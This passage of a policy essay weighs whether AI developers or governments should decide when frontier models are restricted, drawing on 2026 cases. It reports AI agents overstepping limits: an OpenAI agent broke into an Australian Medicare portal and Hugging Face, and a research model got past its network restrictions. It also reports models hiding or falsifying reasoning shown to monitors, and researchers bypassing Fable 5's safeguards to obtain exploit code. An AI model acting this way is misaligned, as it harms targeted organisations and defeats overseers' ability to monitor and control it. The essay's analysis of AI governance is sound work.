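Averages cause a different problem if a mistake could be permanent. Years of benefits from other models can offset a false clearance that costs $20 billion, but not one that kills a large part of humanity, since there may be nobody left to enjoy those benefits. Small risks also add up. A decider with a 1% chance of letting such a catastrophe through on each decision has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 decisions.

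The reply is to first rule out deciders whose risk of permanent disaster is too high, then calculate averages to compare the rest on ordinary harms. This is sound in principle but hard to apply. Keeping the total risk below 1% over 100 decisions would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 per decision, and no decider will judge enough models to demonstrate that. In practice, this means favouring deciders that can start with reversible steps, such as vetted access, and can refuse irreversible ones, such as open weights. Restriction can have permanent effects too. Releasing a restricted model later doesn't help patients who died waiting for a drug it would have helped to find, and a government may never give up an emergency power.

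Demsetz's and Komesar's arguments don't require a single decider to win, and Djankov and colleagues describe their own four strategies as "not mutually exclusive". For instance, a government can write the rules on what companies must tell investors and leave the investors to enforce them in court. In the preprint *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) favour several partly independent centres of control over AI, each watching the others. The candidates still need comparing one by one, because a combination helps only if its members have different faults. If a developer and its auditor both lose money whenever a launch is delayed, the auditor's approval adds little to the developer's own.

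### Five tests for every candidate

The ways in which a decision can go wrong suggest what to look for in a decider. It may clear a dangerous model because it doesn't understand the model, or because it understands and profits anyway. A sound decision can also fail because the decider had no right to make it, made it too late, or couldn't make anyone obey. That gives five questions:

1. Does the decider know enough?
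2. Does it gain from deciding wrongly?
3. May it rightly bind the people affected?
4. Can it act in time?
5. Can it make a refusal hold?

A decider knows enough if it knows what a model can do, what attackers and defenders would do with it, and what users would lose without it. Few bodies know all of this. One reason Djankov and colleagues give for regulating the sale of shares is that a regulator can specialise, while a judge has to hear every kind of case. A decider can also get knowledge from others, but it then depends on them. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that an outside supervisor may rely on the company it supervises for information, access and expertise.

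A decider can gain from wrongly restricting a model as well as from wrongly clearing one. A developer earns money from a model only if it can use or sell it, but an established developer may also profit from rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Some historians see early twentieth-century safety rules for American factories, mines and meatpacking plants as an attempt by large firms to raise small firms' costs. A regulator can be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the interests of the industry it is meant to check. Officials can also have interests of their own, such as avoiding blame for a disaster.

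Even if a decider knew everything and gained nothing from its decisions, people might reasonably ask who put it in charge, and adding up losses doesn't answer that question. A decider has rightful authority over people only if they had some say in granting it and can challenge how it is used. A contract can meet this standard for the companies that sign it, but not for a stranger whose hospital loses power in an attack. An elected legislature does better, though the majority may still put the burden on a minority, and foreigners who would suffer from the same attack have no vote.

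The 2008 financial crisis shows how acting in time can conflict with acting rightfully. When the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed that March, Skeel recounts, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury hastily steered it into a sale to JPMorgan. Congress was almost entirely absent, and passed its main reforms only in July 2010. The deal's terms clearly violated Delaware's merger law, but when shareholders asked a Delaware judge to stop it, the judge declined to rule and left the matter to New York. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury acted in time but stretched the law, while Congress and the Delaware court, which had a better claim to decide, acted late or not at all. Deciders could face the same conflict over a dangerous model, and a late decision would be worse if someone had already published the weights.

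On the fifth question, Rosenbacke and colleagues say a person has control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, stop the system and reverse the decision. The person must also stand to lose something by failing to act. By this standard, an outside evaluator who can only publish a critical report has no control. If a decision can't be reversed, the person must be able to stop it before it takes effect, which for open weights means before publication.

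A decider with nothing to gain from a decision may also have nothing to lose by getting it wrong. An official with no financial interest in AI may be perfectly impartial and still approve a dangerous model, because officials who do so face no consequences. The definition also concerns people and institutions more than technical controls. A company can build a reliable way to shut down its agents and still lack anyone with the information, authority, independence and time to use it.

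A formal power may also fail in practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a stop that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact". They cite the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, which worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Their preprint is more useful as a definition than as evidence. They present its fifty historical examples, from football referees to stock-exchange circuit breakers, only as illustrations, and three of them work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

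A candidate needn't do equally well on all five questions to deserve a part in the decision. The auditor who counted Heron's successful attacks needed knowledge and nothing to gain from the result, but didn't need the power to stop a launch, because the regulator had it. The legislature that set the tolerable risk could get technical knowledge from experts, but they couldn't give it the right to choose how much danger its voters should bear. The regulator had the hardest job because it had to do well on all five questions or rely on others to make up for its weaknesses before the model went on sale.

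## Companies judging their own models

Developers already hold most of the powers over frontier models by default, and there is a serious argument for leaving them there. It has four premises:

1. A developer sees its model before anyone else does.
2. It understands the model better than anyone else does.
3. It can stop the model at once.
4. It suffers if the model does harm, so it has a reason to stop in time.

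If all four are true, an outside decider would arrive later, know less and have less to lose than the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, comes close to this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. But he says they also depend on the choices of the societies that govern it, and that safety depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

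### How far the premises hold

Developers see their models first, and during training usually nobody else is able to decide anything. Some part of the decision will therefore fall to the developer whatever the law is.

A developer can also learn things about a model that outsiders would struggle to find out. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers had been in the model's training data. The company's engineers built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. An outside tester could have run both tests, but without knowing what was in the training data, they would have had trouble judging whether the first result was valid.

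Still, a developer may not know enough to judge its own model, even if it knows more than anyone else. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the document it filed before selling shares to the public, that new abilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed", according to *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (The New Republic, 2026). Testing may also be getting harder. Researchers often check a model's written reasoning for signs of rule-breaking, but *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites people familiar with the most advanced unreleased models who say that some hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors. Developers also have no special knowledge of what criminals are planning or how a rural hospital would cope with an attack.

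OpenAI can stop a model quickly once someone gives the order, but someone has to notice the problem first. By November it had a control that cuts off further output from research work within 35 seconds, according to IT Home's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). In August it aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Earlier in the summer the monitoring hadn't covered every run in which a model used tools, and OpenAI took almost eight weeks to record that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website.

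The weakest premise in the case for letting companies judge their own models is that developers suffer enough when their models do harm. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, thinks a developer whose model caused damage would face "incredible" civil and criminal liability. But many victims of a cyberattack never learn which model the attacker used, and a company can't pay out more than it owns.

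Suppose that restricting a safe model would cost its developer $3 billion in lost sales, and that clearing a dangerous one would cost it $2 billion in damages and lost customers. By the rule *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*), the developer gains from a restriction only if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 60%. The trade ministry in the earlier example, which counted all the harm to the public, had a cut-off of 20%. If both read the same tests correctly and honestly estimate a 40% chance that the model is dangerous, the ministry restricts the model and the developer sells it.

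Damage to a company's reputation could raise its private losses far above $2 billion. Before Anthropic listed its shares, estimates of its value went as high as $2 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). A scandal that wiped out a tenth of that would cost its owners $200 billion, and fear of such a loss might make a developer more cautious than the ministry. The events of 2026 so far give little support to this idea. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, even though the public learned in that quarter that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and the Australian website. This evidence is limited because it covers only one quarter, and Zvi also thinks that Anthropic's models were relatively weak at the time.

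### Restraint on record

Companies have held models back voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to the partners in Project Glasswing, though it had no cyber threshold that required this. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports. Anthropic deserves credit for this, but no rule would have stopped it from releasing the model to everyone.

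OpenAI did have a rule for Astra. On 7 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", its upper threshold for cyber abilities. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

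The company also paused other work that summer. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was over the Critical threshold. In the same announcement it judged its safeguards good enough for release, with the most advanced cyber abilities reserved for a small group of testers. So one company had written the threshold, measured the model against it and cleared the model, all within 25 days of its first warning. In tests designed to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. That leaves about one request in twelve for other filters to catch. OpenAI didn't estimate how much harm would get past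 all of them, so outsiders could see that the safeguards had improved but couldn't judge whether they were sufficient.

The new controls failed on 20 September, when a research model in training got round its network restrictions and reached the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT Home reports. The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found that the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

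Anthropic then delayed training as well. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that the company moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January. He says the company did this to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as intended). He adds that no incident prompted the delay, and that six weeks is a lot when the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

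These cases show that companies sometimes restrict profitable models. They can't be used to estimate how often companies misjudge their models, because companies announce the models they hold back but have little reason to disclose that they released one they should have held back.

### Rules that a company can rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the company's original promise to pause if it couldn't keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By Amodei's dates, Anthropic began to hold Mythos back in the same month.

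Under the old text, a critic only had to show that the safeguards were inadequate. Under the new one, Anthropic can also answer that its lead is too small, and outsiders can't easily check this because the relevant rival models may be unreleased. Anthropic's argument against stopping alone is reasonable for a single company, but it means the promise stops applying when competition is closest, which is when the public would most need it.

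Anthropic still pauses when it chooses to. Zvi reads its prospectus as saying that the company won't slow frontier development alone, because only industry-wide pacing would work. But Tech Trenches points out that, according to the same prospectus, Anthropic put off training a new model for more than a month. Anthropic was more cautious in 2026 than its policy required, but it could change this without notice.

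OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its own framework, just as Astra was approaching the top cyber threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) connects the rewrite to the models' progress. The timing looks bad, but the changes OpenAI had already made mostly tightened its safeguards. It isolated risky work from the internet and extended its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Companies need to rewrite rules that no longer fit their models, but a company that wants to launch a model can also loosen the rule that prevents the launch, without any outsider's agreement.

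### The Medicare portal

Outsiders can judge a company's decisions only if they know what its models have done. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental model to research public spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. The dates below come mostly from government emails and messages, which a minister released in November and Information Age pieced together in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

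| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the break-in internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the break-in |
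| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |

OpenAI therefore knew for at least 29 days before it told the victim, and its first message went to an address for tip-offs from the public. In that time it published two long accounts of its safety work, on 18 August and 1 September, and in the second it cleared Astra for release. Both accounts discussed the Hugging Face break-in, which was already public, but did not mention Medicare.

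The email was also wrong, or at least incomplete, on one point. In it, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that by the end of September, OpenAI said the model had accessed credentials, internal files and statistics. OpenAI still maintained that the model hadn't reached any patient's records.

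Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October. He said the company had wanted more facts before it spoke to anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also testified that staff had treated the break-in as a technical matter to raise with technical colleagues, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Neither explanation suggests a plot to hide the break-in, and the Australian government itself took nine days to pass the news from an inbox to the prime minister's office. OpenAI has since become faster, telling the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

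But Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare break-in if OpenAI hadn't reported it. By October the company had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions. It was spending over $500,000 a day searching for more, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the review went back to November 2025. A less scrupulous company could save that money by not searching, and would then have no incidents to report. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would support a legal duty to report such incidents.

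### Models that never leave the building

A company can refuse to release a model but keep using it. On 24 November, Mills reported in Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. She had more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees and researchers with direct knowledge of the issue feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several employees called their executives out of touch with the danger.

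OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and cited its training delay. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the article included no response from executives to the specific charge about profit.

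The sources were anonymous, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues disagree. Their fear is also a prediction about what executives will do. It still deserves some weight, because the case for self-regulation relies on a developer's staff understanding its model best. A developer that makes this case can't easily dismiss staff who call the model unsafe.

A company can profit greatly from a model without releasing it, which complicates the charge that executives will release too much. If it keeps its best model secret, it can use the model to write software, make discoveries and train the next model, while rivals can't study or copy its answers. Zvi describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI faster. Mills reports that some people favour keeping the best models inside the companies and selling outsiders narrower products built with them. Executives could then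 obey a rule against dangerous releases and still profit from the model. The public would know less about what the company had and would still be exposed to any agent that escaped.

According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. Research on safety and security is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies.

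### Who can refuse

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, reviews models and makes recommendations. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders then decide, and a safety committee of the board oversees them. The process OpenAI described in November includes roles for both the advisory group and the board committee.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds special shares that give it no financial stake in the company but let it elect a majority of the directors, with complications over one seat. The founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the ordinary vote, however many new shares the company sells. Together with employees, who have special votes of their own, they can overrule the trust. Zvi considers the trust a good governance body but doesn't think it is equipped to judge AI safety.

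As far as outsiders can tell, management supported every act of restraint described above, so nobody has seen whether OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust could stop a launch that the chief executive wanted.

An employee who objects has some legal protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers from punishing staff who work on serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The act protects reports to managers and public authorities, but not to journalists. It counts only billion-dollar or mass-casualty incidents as catastrophes, so an employee worried about something like the Medicare break-in might need to show that the company had breached the act to be protected.

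Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, which changed some of these incentives. The Los Angeles Times writes that public shareholders will have "zero voice" in how the company is run. They can vote on ordinary matters, but the founders can always outvote them, so they can't use their votes to force an early release or prevent one. They can sell their shares, and a falling price hurts founders and employees who own stock. A listing also makes false statements to investors riskier. A company that exaggerated its safety work in a financial filing could face a lawsuit even if no model had hurt anyone, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders.

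### The White House accord

A company that holds back may lose customers to a rival, so companies might do better to commit to limits jointly. The accord of September 2026 could have been such an agreement. According to the Associated Press, six executives signed it with President Trump: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Huang. Trump has called for "self-policing" by the industry.

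Companies can solve the problem collectively only if all the important ones take part, agree on when to stop, and have some way to catch and punish any that don't stop. Five large American developers signed, which is a good start, but no Chinese developer did. Huang's signature adds little restraint, because Nvidia earns money when the other five train more models.

The accord's four layers of control specify who should check a company's models, but not when the company must restrict one. A developer could set up all four layers and still approve every model it built by setting its own limit on tolerable risk. If it ignored its auditor, the other five developers would have no formal way to punish it.

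The accord may still be useful. Outsiders will be able to see whether each company has hired its auditor by 31 December, and a chief executive who promised independent checks in front of the president will find it awkward to argue that a law requiring them is impossible. But the companies' existing safety frameworks are a stronger restraint on a company that badly wants to launch a model, because they contain thresholds and the accord does not.

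### Is danger good advertising?

Many people suspect that companies call a model "too dangerous to release" as a sales pitch. Customers and investors may conclude that the company has something extraordinary, and nobody can easily disprove it while the model is unreleased. Tech Trenches makes this case against Anthropic's training delay. Only Anthropic knew the original start date and will know when training begins, and it decides when its safeguards are ready. Meanwhile, its products came out on time. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and two more models ten days before it listed its shares.

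Anthropic's share price is a poor guide to whether talk of danger attracts investors. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay became news, but index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. The shares had fallen below their initial price in premarket trading on the day Axios published the employees' warnings, so if investors reward such talk, they don't do it reliably.

There is better evidence that the danger is real. Astra found flaws that nobody had reported, and OpenAI's agents broke into real organisations. The month of silence about a hacked government website is unlikely to have been marketing. Anthropic also disclosed the training delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. For that reason, even Tech Trenches accepts that the company rescheduled something. Anthropic probably lost part of its lead by holding Mythos back for months, though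 the only estimate of that loss comes from Amodei.

A company's warning about its own model can be true and also help sales. Zvi takes roughly this view of Anthropic's record in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where he finds that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. Suspicion about a company's motives does the most damage when it leads people to ignore a correct warning, and the company can't remove that suspicion with more announcements. Amodei now wants Congress to make every frontier developer, including Anthropic, wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. Such a law might favour established companies that can afford the wait. It would also give officials a reason to ask for the dates that only Anthropic now has.

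## Governments

A developer bears only part of the harm that its model does, and a government is supposed to act for the people who bear the rest. Supporters of government control can argue from there:

1. A government answers to the people whom a dangerous model would harm.
2. It can compel a developer that doesn't want to stop.
3. It has security information that companies lack, such as what foreign hackers are planning.
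4. So a government can choose the tolerable risk on the public's behalf, judge models against it and make a refusal hold.

Most countries already accept this reasoning for medicines and aircraft. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, points out that drug companies can't approve their own drugs. He adds that OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals to build a data centre than to release the models they create with it.

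Each of the first three claims is only partly true. Voters can remove a government that exposes them to danger, but they have to wait for an election. A government can compel only companies whose staff and servers are within its reach. Officials also keep much of their security information secret, so outsiders can't easily tell a well-informed ruling from an arbitrary one.

### Discretion and statute

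When a government restricts AI models through executive discretion, officials decide each case on grounds they choose and don't have to publish. When it uses a statute with published criteria, the legislature sets out when an agency may restrict a model, the agency must give reasons that fit those criteria, and the developer can ask a court to overturn the decision.

The regulator in the Heron example worked under a statute. Heron's developer knew the limit was three successes in twenty attempts and could have gone to court if the auditor had miscounted. An official with discretion could have restricted Heron after one success, or after an informal warning.

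Discretion is faster and can deal with dangers that legislators didn't foresee. But voters can't judge a decision without seeing the reasons for it, and developers can't comply in advance with criteria they don't know. Discretion also makes it easier for officials to punish a company they dislike, which Djankov and colleagues count among the losses from dictatorship. The United States relied mostly on discretion in 2026, so its record that year is a good test of this approach.

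### The order of 2 June

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models on 21 May. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), he rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after the investor David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. He signed a weaker version on 2 June.

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a process with four steps:

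1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold on it.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would reach the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
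4. The government and the developer together choose which partners get early access.

A developer can decline to take part in any step that involves it, and nobody can sue to enforce the order. The process covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

The order's clause on licensing is narrower than many people assumed. Nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for AI models, but the clause doesn't stop officials from requiring one under another law, which they did ten days later. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as voluntary in form but saw it as the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release.

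The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary part of the process. On 3 August an official said they had met the deadline, but wouldn't say what the framework contained or when companies would start to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources who said on 4 August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and would give details only to participating companies. CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

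Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them. That reason doesn't apply to the rest of the framework, which is supposed to cover matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and the choice of trusted partners. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. Officials also told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

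In October a new presidential task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) covers its first steps. The task force helps to carry out the companies' accord with the president, but the accord is voluntary, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not report an incident.

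### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic launched two versions of one model. It gave the public Claude Fable 5, with strong filters against cyber misuse, and gave a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer filters. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

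Officials learned of Amazon's report and held several tense calls with Amodei. Sacks said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior official told Politico that the government had begged the company for hours to cooperate and that export controls were "a last resort".

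The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred every foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, and American law also counts showing such technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. They fitted this problem badly because, on paper, they would have let an American criminal keep using Fable but not a Canadian hospital. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes export controls, but it gives officials wide latitude and exempts their decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so in practice a developer that receives a letter imposing these controls has to negotiate.

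Anthropic negotiated for more than two weeks. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security problems, tell officials about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

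Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable. It also reports that every model tested, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code. If so, the bypass added almost no risk, and the shutdown deprived users of Fable without taking anything useful from attackers.

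Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a strong interest in getting its product back. The tests also covered only what Amazon had reported, whereas officials feared that the bypass might unlock Mythos's other abilities. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon should be considered serious. But Anthropic says that the government gave it only verbal evidence, and that CAISI's researchers judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. On the public evidence, the shutdown looks like a false restriction.

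The pause may still have been reasonable for a day or two, because on 12 June nobody in government could be sure how far the bypass went, and a pause on a hosted model is easy to reverse. Officials could then have run Amazon's technique on older models to see whether Fable added anything to what those models could already do. That test should have taken days at most, but the public had to wait almost three weeks.

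### Customers approved one at a time

The White House had already tried to limit access to an Anthropic model that spring. Anthropic had shared Mythos Preview with about 50 organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their software, and planned to add another 70. The White House objected, citing national security and doubting that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

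On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 became partly available again, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration would get its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Officials had asked OpenAI to stagger the release and were approving access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Officials reportedly considered the model about as capable as Anthropic's restricted ones.

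*OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed but said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default". OpenAI also argued that keeping the best tools from companies and software engineers leaves important systems easier to attack.

OpenAI could in theory have refused the government's request, but it had just watched the Commerce Department force its main rival's best models offline. A company in that position has good reason to treat a request as an order. A request is also harder to challenge than an order, because there is no formal decision to take to court.

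### Was it political?

Critics make three charges against the administration: that nobody knew the criteria, that it was punishing Anthropic, and that it favoured Americans.

There is very strong evidence that the government's criteria were unclear. The directive gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). When the controls ended, Fox Business could not establish which changes had persuaded officials (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable had "alignment" with American interests, a term that could mean almost anything, from security to trade policy. Anthropic also warned that no developer could launch a model if a narrow bypass were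 enough to recall it, because no known safeguard resists every bypass.

The charge of retaliation is much harder to settle. Anthropic had lobbied against the administration's attempt to override state AI laws and was suing the Pentagon over military use of its models. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness", which suggests some anger. Sacks denied any link to the earlier disputes. Amazon's report was real, and two weeks later the government also limited OpenAI, which was not involved in those disputes. However, OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order after launch.

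Officials may also have had a reason they couldn't discuss. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* cites a person familiar with the matter as saying the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. If that was true, it would explain the haste and the focus on foreigners. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in its talks about the bypass. The letter could therefore have resulted from a secret intelligence report or a political grudge, and neither Anthropic nor voters could tell which.

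The government favoured Americans. Export controls discriminate by nationality, and American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back. A government's first duty is to its own citizens, and it can vet domestic companies more easily than foreign ones. But hospitals and banks around the world run the same software. If American defenders find a flaw first and the fix is slow to reach other countries, users there stay exposed to any attacker who finds it independently.

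The restrictions also hurt the administration's effort to sell American AI abroad. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes a programme Trump created in July 2025 to sell allies complete packages of American chips, software and models. A foreign ministry that had bought such a package could now see that Washington might suddenly switch it off. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes the crackdown as a warning to foreign buyers not to build their future on American AI.

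After these events, neither company asked the government to stay out. Anthropic said on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On 30 November Amodei went further and asked Congress to let the government halt the development of models too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’: Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for reining in advanced AI*. Several bills before Congress would create such a power.

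### Who captures whom

A statute would give developers clear rules, but they might shape those rules to suit themselves. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek regulation and that it mostly serves them. A government can pay an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or help fix prices, and the industry can offer politicians votes and money in return. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier lorries where farmers owned many of them, and where rail journeys were too long for lorries to compete. Road quality partly explained the limits, but so did the interests of farmers and railways.

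Regulation of frontier models could favour large developers by protecting them from new competitors. If a licence required $50 million of tests, a trillion-dollar company could easily afford them, but a start-up might never launch. Sacks made this argument against licensing, and he kept licensing out of the June order to avoid what he considers "regulatory capture" by the biggest labs, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Yet the voluntary process has a similar flaw. Three of the largest developers commented on the draft, and the AI Now Institute notes that only companies taking part will learn the details, so a small company outside the process can't read rules that its biggest rivals helped to shape.

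Companies can also use their influence to keep rules weak. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. They most often mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others. Because this evidence comes from interviews about experts' concerns, it can't establish how often industry influence has these effects.

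These two worries make it hard to interpret a developer's request for regulation. Amodei's proposal could be an honest response to danger or a way to slow down competitors. The request alone doesn't show which, but the proposal's details help. A rule that would have stopped Anthropic's own most profitable model is less suspicious than one that Anthropic already meets and its rivals don't.

Stigler's theory also overstates industry's control over government. In the late 1970s and 1980, Congress removed rules that protected airlines and trucking companies from competition, over the objections of most of those companies. A government controlled by the largest AI developers would be unlikely to have shut down Anthropic's flagship model. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and stood to lose from the shutdown, which weakens any suspicion that it used the government against a competitor to its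 own models.

A regulator can become dependent on an industry because the industry has the experts, even without bribery or lobbying. Boeing can't approve its own aircraft, as Sanger says, but the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Anthropic promised in June to have its technical staff work alongside government evaluators and to supply computing power for government tests. That should improve the tests, but evaluators who rely on a company's engineers and computers may find it harder to fail its model.

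### A state that wants the model for itself

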